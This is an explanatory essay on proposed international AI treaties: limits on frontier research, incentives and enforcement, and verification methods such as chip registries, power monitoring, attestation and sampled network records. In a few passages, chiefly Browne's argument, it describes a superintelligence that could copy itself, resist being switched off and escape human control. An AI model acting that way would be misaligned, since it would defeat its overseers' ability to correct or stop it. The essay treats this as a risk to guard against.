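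The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scientists could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial automation. An international body would decide which projects to restrict. This would often be difficult, because a better way to train a model on protein data may also be a better way to train a chatbot.

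Some precedents for restricting research should worry researchers. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is conceived, even when a private citizen thinks of it, and the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The US government also classed encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, which held back its private use. Encryption now protects ordinary online payments, so a government can misjudge which research is too dangerous for commerce.

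Companies might find secrecy easier to accept than a ban on research, since they already hide many of their methods from competitors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends that AI developers secure their algorithms and training data. Outsiders would then have to rely on published work, which might be several months behind. That would slow the spread of dangerous methods, but also make it harder for small companies and universities to compete with the firms that already have those methods.

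### Would any government gain from superintelligence?

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should be able to agree on a ban on superintelligence, because none would benefit from a technology that nobody can control. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the London defence think tank RUSI, he writes that a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself or resist being switched off. A superintelligence could do both, so the country that built it would be in as much danger as its rivals. He wants Britain to ban developing superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition for a worldwide ban. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so even a national ban would affect a leading developer, though the company could move the work abroad.

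Browne's argument is very strong if superintelligence is certain to escape control, but it becomes weaker as governments grow more confident that they could control it. Suppose a government puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and expects to win a lasting advantage otherwise. Building superintelligence looks worthwhile to it if

0.9 × value of winning > 0.1 × loss from catastrophe

If leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the gamble makes sense only if winning is worth more than a ninth of what they would lose in the catastrophe. Most leaders would presumably value their country's survival at far more than nine times any victory. But if they put the chance at 1%, winning would need to be worth only a ninety-ninth of the loss, and some might take the gamble.

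Experts disagree about that chance. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% put the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Browne argues, in effect, that this uncertainty is not reassuring. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated that it was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has done a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

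A government that shares Browne's fears may still want to build superintelligence first if it expects a rival to build it anyway. Rendall and colleagues describe how far this thinking has spread in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think racing is a mistake, because the rival could win, the race could set off a war, or humanity could lose control. They also see little sign so far that China is determined to race.

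The size of the lost benefits is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas take years to get through procurement and production. A government that believes the forecast would expect to give up far more by signing than one that agrees with the sceptics. It should also worry more about losing control, because systems that could deliver so much progress would be more powerful.

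### Who would hold the power?

A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would give a few governments a great deal of authority. Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto any decision. Other countries could recommend changes but not vote on them. The coalition would track chips, monitor training and interview researchers. Members could sabotage or bomb a data centre anywhere if they had credible evidence that someone was using it to develop superintelligence. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be presumed to be doing so.

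The draft includes limits on this power. Attacks are meant to be a last resort, and a member may not use them to seize territory or overthrow a government. The council can review an attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Small countries would have reason to fear that the two largest AI powers would enforce the rules strictly on everyone else.

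Scher and colleagues reply that the world is heading for something worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power, with very little public oversight. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade people who think superintelligence is decades away or impossible, because they would see the treaty as creating new surveillance powers to prevent something they do not expect soon, if ever.

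### Sharing the benefits

Countries without leading AI companies would want something in return for accepting limits, as they did when they gave up nuclear weapons. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that richer countries could share:

- resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and training for engineers;
- access to finished AI systems, for example through lower prices in poorer countries;
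- money, such as a share of AI companies' profits.

Governments could make access to AI conditional on safety standards. Sharing the benefits of AI might also reduce the pressure to race, because countries that fell behind would miss out on less. But people in more than 150 countries have already downloaded free models hundreds of millions of times, which makes the offer of access a weaker incentive. Clare and colleagues also warn that companies may refuse to share profits and that poorer countries could become dependent on foreign suppliers.

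Giving members access to finished systems fits best with a limit on training, because people can use a model from anywhere while the chips stay in a few monitored data centres. If the coalition gave every member its own chips, inspectors would have many more sites to watch. Governments that want to develop their own AI would find remote access a poor substitute, however. Money would give them more choice, but a treaty that limited future AI would also reduce the profits available to share.

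Restricting trade with outsiders is another way to attract members, and it worked well for the Montreal Protocol. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which countries would have to limit their trade in AI products with any country that lacked a safety certificate. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar incentive, because non-members would need special permission to buy AI chips. Losing access to chips would be a powerful threat while a few companies in a few places make nearly all the advanced ones, but the threat would weaken as more countries learned to make their own.

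### A new agency or existing regulators?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor frontier AI and a Secure Chips Agreement to deny the most advanced chips to countries that stay out. The two would support each other, as the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty do. The IAEA was about a decade old when governments agreed on the treaty, so an AI agency could begin with modest technical work while governments negotiated binding limits.

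In their AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn, who favour regulating AI sector by sector, describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. Such a cartel works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. If freely available models become good enough for most businesses and armies, countries will have less reason to want restricted chips, and a cartel that controls those chips will have less to offer.

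The sector standards that Horowitz and Kahn propose would cost businesses the least of any approach, because companies could develop whatever they liked and would only have to show that a product was safe for its purpose. Medical regulators also know far more about testing a diagnostic tool than a new AI agency would. But sector regulators usually become involved when a company wants to sell something, so none would be responsible for a general model that was dangerous before it reached the market, or that its developer used only to build better models. The proposal is therefore a good way to govern most commercial AI, but it would do little to prevent superintelligence, which Horowitz and Kahn doubt is a real enough danger to plan for.

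### How the limits could end

A company deciding whether to fight a treaty would want to know how long the treaty might last. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit on training compute, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. None of the earlier treaties he examined, on subjects from warships to the climate, specifies when its purpose would be achieved, though they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

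Each way of deciding when to relax the limits has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to check but may arrive before AI is safe, and developers could spend the time before it preparing to resume. A rule based on progress in safety research would follow the danger more closely, but governments would struggle to agree on how much progress was enough. They could instead wait for a period without AI accidents, but they might learn little about much larger models from the safe use of small ones. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

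Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre.

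The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires a year's notice to withdraw. A country that left would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Those terms might keep a small country in, but neither the United States nor China would be likely to comply after deciding to leave. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under an "extraordinary events" clause that the draft repeats almost word for word.

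The two plans also favor opposite sides when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume development could let the treaty expire by refusing to extend it. Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before the limits could rise permanently, so either could keep them in place for as long as the other remained a member. Investors would much prefer Finke's plan, because a five-year pause would delay the profits they expect from more advanced AI, while a pause lasting decades would wipe out most of the present value of those profits.

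## How could compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

A limit on training compute would bring foreign inspectors into data centres that serve both companies and armies and hold some of their most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) describes the ideal as a scheme that shows each side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Harack, writing in Lawfare in April 2026, thinks governments can verify what others do with AI, though not easily. The methods that protect secrets best are mostly still designs, and those that work today either give a rough picture or depend on the owner's cooperation.

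### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley considers a deliberately demanding case, an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it starts. Declared runs could go ahead under monitoring, so the agreement would give warning without capping either country's AI. Both governments might want this if they expected to keep developing AI anyway, because knowing what a rival is doing reduces the need to prepare for the worst. But a government that expected to win a lasting lead would have little reason to declare its runs.

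Monitors would have to check that each declared run was as large as its owner said, and that there were no undeclared runs. Ruling out undeclared runs is harder, because monitors would need to know about every large group of chips. They might ask how many chips each site has, how the chips are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what program they are running.

Most of this information would come from companies. National laws would require AI developers, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A technical body run by both governments would receive narrow extracts from these records and compare them with chip inventories. If the two did not match, it could ask for managed access, as chemical weapons inspectors can. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would have to cooperate too.

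The monitors could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites support its armed forces. They could tell how often a company runs experiments even from totals with no technical detail. A rival could combine those totals with satellite pictures, job advertisements and chip purchases to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the inspected side has to consider what its records might reveal in future.

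Finally, monitors have to detect a violation early enough for governments to act. Suppose a secret training run takes 90 days, monitors notice it on day 50, and the two governments need 45 days to settle the dispute. The model would be finished five days before the settlement, and its owner could already have copied it. Daley says that monitoring of this kind "provides information, not a warning". He recommends checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that both sides agree on beforehand, starting with extra inspections or a suspension of market access.

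### How ready the methods are

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement from published work. The methods an international treaty most needs were the least developed. The table uses Ansari's ratings where available, but its entries for the secrets at risk are rough judgements.

| Method | What it can show | Secret at risk | Readiness |
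|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns advanced chips | Expansion plans and national capacity | Near-term |
| Location check | A chip is within a certain distance | Sites of military computers | Near-term |
| Power and satellite data | A large site exists and is running | When the site is busy | Usable now, but coarse |
| Workload classification | Work looks like training or something else | Pace of experiments | Usable now with a cooperative owner |
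| Attestation by the chip | Which program ran | Little, if the chip is trustworthy | Needs research |
| Sampled network records | Work ran as declared | Customer data and training methods, if protection fails | A proposed design |
| On-site inspection | Equipment matches the declaration | Layout, suppliers and military customers | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | A hidden project exists | Anything the person knows | Usable now |

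### Tracking chips and watching power

A registry would give every advanced chip a number and track it from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced classes of chip in 2023, so registering new chips would be fairly simple. Barnett expects much more trouble with chips that companies have already sold, particularly smuggled ones, which have no formal records. Armed forces may also keep chips at bases they refuse to open to inspectors, and even an honest government would then struggle to prove that it had no hidden computers there.

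A registry records where chips should be, and a location check can test whether they are. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 km a second,

distance ≤ 300,000 km per second × delay ÷ 2

A server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could run these checks for under $1 million over several years. An American exporter could then check that a chip it sold to Malaysia had not gone to another continent, though the delay would not reveal what the chip was computing.

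Power use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site does. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the other equipment, a site using 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips. Satellites can detect a large site's heat without anyone going inside, so this evidence reveals few of its owner's secrets. But climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead to a false alarm.

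*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much undeclared work a site could hide behind its declared work. If inspectors had only a meter reading, the site could hide a great deal. Inspectors could reduce that amount by repeating some of the declared work on their own computers and measuring the energy it takes, but no verifier can yet do everything the tightest estimate requires. Inspectors would also need access to the work they repeat, which raises the problem of secrecy again.

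### Telling training from inference

A treaty that limits training but lets people use existing models needs a way to tell the two apart. Software can do this from signs such as power use, network traffic and how hard the chips are working, without reading anyone's data. According to Ansari, such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. These tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an owner trying to defeat it.

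Even a rate of 95% would produce many false alarms if illegal runs were rare. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are large training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 19 of the training runs, but also 49 of the other 980 jobs. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false, and investigating each one would mean looking more closely at a customer's work.

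Chips could also provide evidence of compliance. Some AI chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement, called an attestation, about what they ran. In principle, a developer could use attestations to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model or the data. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that attestation did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include all frontier training. Meters built into chips to count operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

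Both sides would also have to trust whoever made the chip. China has little reason to accept an American chip's signature as proof that an American laboratory is complying, and the United States would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) therefore proposes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips.

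### Records that stay in the building

In Cankaya's design, checking a data centre would work like this:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic passing between the AI servers and the outside.
2. They turn each record into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the record. The other government receives only the signed hashes.
3. The owner keeps the full records on site.
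4. Inspectors later choose some records at random, and the owner enters them into a sealed computer system in the same building.
5. Computers supplied by both sides repeat the work and compare the results. They release only an answer in a form that both governments have agreed on, such as whether the work was a permitted use of an approved model.

The inspecting government would never receive a customer's messages or a company's model, even in encrypted form. It could also run new checks on old records if the rules changed. The system could be installed in existing data centres. Cankaya thinks companies will accept it only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

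Random checks can be effective even when they are rare. If inspectors check a share s of the records and the owner has falsified k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If inspectors sample one record in 1,000 and 3,000 records have been falsified, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Those odds would discourage a government that badly wants to avoid being caught. But sampling only covers work done on monitored equipment, so it can't detect work at a data centre that inspectors have not found.

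Researchers have started work on some of the parts needed for such checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses the excuse that AI models never give exactly the same result twice. It shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's output bit for bit if they know certain settings, so the comparison is pass or fail.

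Cankaya's paper is a working draft that invites experts to find its mistakes. The complete system would also need guards, cameras and inspections to stop either side from tampering with the equipment. A failed check might have an innocent cause, such as a faulty chip. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but it would deter nobody if they accepted every excuse. The two governments would have to agree in advance how to investigate a failed check, and each step of the investigation would presumably reveal a little more secret information.

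### How much can a yes or no reveal?

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which means telling the inspector as little as possible beyond whether the other side has complied. Researchers demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley notes that this does not establish that monitoring for a whole treaty could protect secrets from a determined state.

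*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a related idea. An AI auditor runs in a protected area of a computer, where it reads private files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private and asking, for instance, whether it did what the paper described. The system could tell a paper's own code from code that belonged to a different paper.

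The most an outsider could learn is easy to work out. One choice among four answers carries two bits of information, so 40 questions release at most

40 × 2 = 80 bits

A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so copying it this way would take about 100 billion such sessions. But even a few bits can be valuable. A competitor who learned from one answer that a laboratory had abandoned an expensive training method might save hundreds of millions of dollars. Limits would therefore need to cover the subject of the questions as well as their number.

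The 80 bits are a calculated maximum, and Rowstron did not measure how much of it a hostile questioner could use. The auditor must also be capable enough to understand what it reads. In the prototype, this could mean sending some of the private files to an outside company's more powerful model, which an AI laboratory would be unlikely to agree to if that company were a competitor.

### Why weapons software is harder

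An army can change a weapon's software after inspectors leave, and Lamberth and Scharre point out that this is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant. An inspector might confirm that a drone needs a person's approval to attack, and the army could install software without that requirement the next day.

Inspectors also have no instrument for finding harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes. Some researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

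Inspectors could use a hash to check that a weapon's software had not changed since their last visit, without seeing the software itself. They would still have to know that the weapon was running the software they had checked, and that it would behave lawfully in battle. The first is hard to confirm even for commercial products. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model someone had tested was the one customers were using.

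Continuous monitoring could reveal any change, but Lamberth and Scharre warn that a routine improvement just before a conflict could look like a violation. If a treaty fixed the permitted functions in hardware instead, an army would have to replace the chip to correct a fault or respond to a new kind of jamming. Few generals would accept that limitation in a weapon they expected to use.

### Why research is harder to check than chips

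Researchers can invent better ways to train frontier models using very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half came from work that used less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, too few for any known method to detect reliably. Researchers often need more chips to test whether an idea works at a large scale, and those tests would be easier to detect.

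Inspectors can also track AI researchers. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention. This method will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people whose departure from their jobs could be noticed. Barnett adds that a government unwilling to open its military data centres will probably not open its classified research programmes either, so it could not show that it had no secret AI project.

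*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 methods and rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's country present. A whistleblower can report that a secret project exists without revealing how it works, but an interview might easily stray into methods the employer wants to keep private.

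Inspectors could be based permanently at known laboratories, as American nuclear regulators have been at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read all the code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also review the training code on large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, because a secret project might want to use those clusters to apply its discoveries. Commercial secrecy is a much bigger obstacle to these inspections than to counting chips, because inspectors would see the training methods themselves.

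Monitoring employees' computers, searching homes and questioning scientists would also give a government many ways to harass critics or suppress legitimate research. The paper gives a speculative estimate that making frontier research illegal would by itself cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors avoid crimes. Inspectors would then have much less to find, but the estimate depends on people believing the law will be enforced.

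### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They gave up on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground testing legal.

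Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union has 100 unexplained tremors a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would give them about a 14% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would give them 31%. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious tremors would do better. Whether 14% is enough depends on how much a secret test would matter and how badly the Soviet Union wanted to avoid exposure, which seismologists could not determine.

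Technical evidence narrowed the disagreement. The Americans had earlier asked for 20 inspections a year, and they lowered that number partly because seismology improved. But each government still had to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley describes how opponents of a ban emphasized a real technique for muffling underground explosions and treated any chance of a hidden test as a reason to refuse. Supporters stressed how hard the technique would be to use and the consequences for a country caught using it.

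How strict a treaty's checks seem also depends on how much weight each feature gets. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored 31 arms control agreements on six features, including how far inspectors could go and how independent they were. Its online tool lets readers change the weight of each feature, which changes the ranking. A treaty may seem strict to someone who cares most about independent inspectors but weak to someone with other priorities.

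Governments negotiating a compute threshold would have to decide how big a hidden training run the monitors must be able to find, how quickly and with what probability. Opponents of the treaty could point to a conceivable way of cheating and call the whole agreement unverifiable. Some of these objections would be right, which would make the others harder to dismiss.

### Daley's feedback loop

Coe and Vaynman showed that inspection can reveal too much to be safe. Daley argues that AI makes this trade-off worse over time, because attempts to solve one part of the problem aggravate another:

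1. A government fears that monitors will learn too much, so it gives them less data.
2. The other government becomes less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks mean more intrusion, which strengthens the original fear.

Better AI may not make it easier to check compliance without exposing secrets. It could find a hidden training run in data that earlier systems could not interpret, but it could also find commercial and military secrets in the same data. A government that knows this may refuse to hand over even records that look harmless.

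This loop could plausibly happen, but it is not inevitable. After decades of Soviet refusals, the superpowers accepted intrusive inspections of their missiles in 1987 because both governments had come to want the agreement. AI inspections could be harder to agree on because commercial customers might object, and missile sites had no such customers.

To limit what monitoring reveals, Daley suggests that designers make the data filterable, so that the inspected side can check what each channel collects, keeps and passes on. Daley also suggests that governments test a channel before relying on it, to see what it reveals after repeated questions and when a rival combines the answers with other information. Filtering would ensure that the treaty gave intelligence agencies little extra help, though it could not restrain agencies that obtain information elsewhere.

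Daley also wants laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists to test monitoring systems together before governments commit to a position. They would agree beforehand on what kind of cheating to test for and publish how uncertain the results were. Anyone who later invented a new objection would then have to contend with measurements that both sides had helped make.

Seismologists did something similar from 1976, when an international group of experts began developing ways to monitor nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 drew on their work, and its monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. But the treaty is still not in force, because the United States and several other countries have not ratified it. Joint testing can resolve many technical doubts without creating the political will to join a treaty. It also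 took 20 years to get from the expert group to the treaty, which would be far too long for AI.

Compliance would be easier to check if the agreement only provided early warning, since governments might accept weaker evidence for a warning than for a binding cap on their own AI. Companies could keep selling and improving their products, and would mainly lose some privacy about when they train large models. But a government warned of a dangerous training run would have no right under the agreement to stop it.

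Barnett describes a last resort for governments that want to stop training but cannot agree on how to monitor it. They could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the machines had no power. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about anyone's models or customers, because nothing would be running. But the businesses that used those chips would lose their AI as well.
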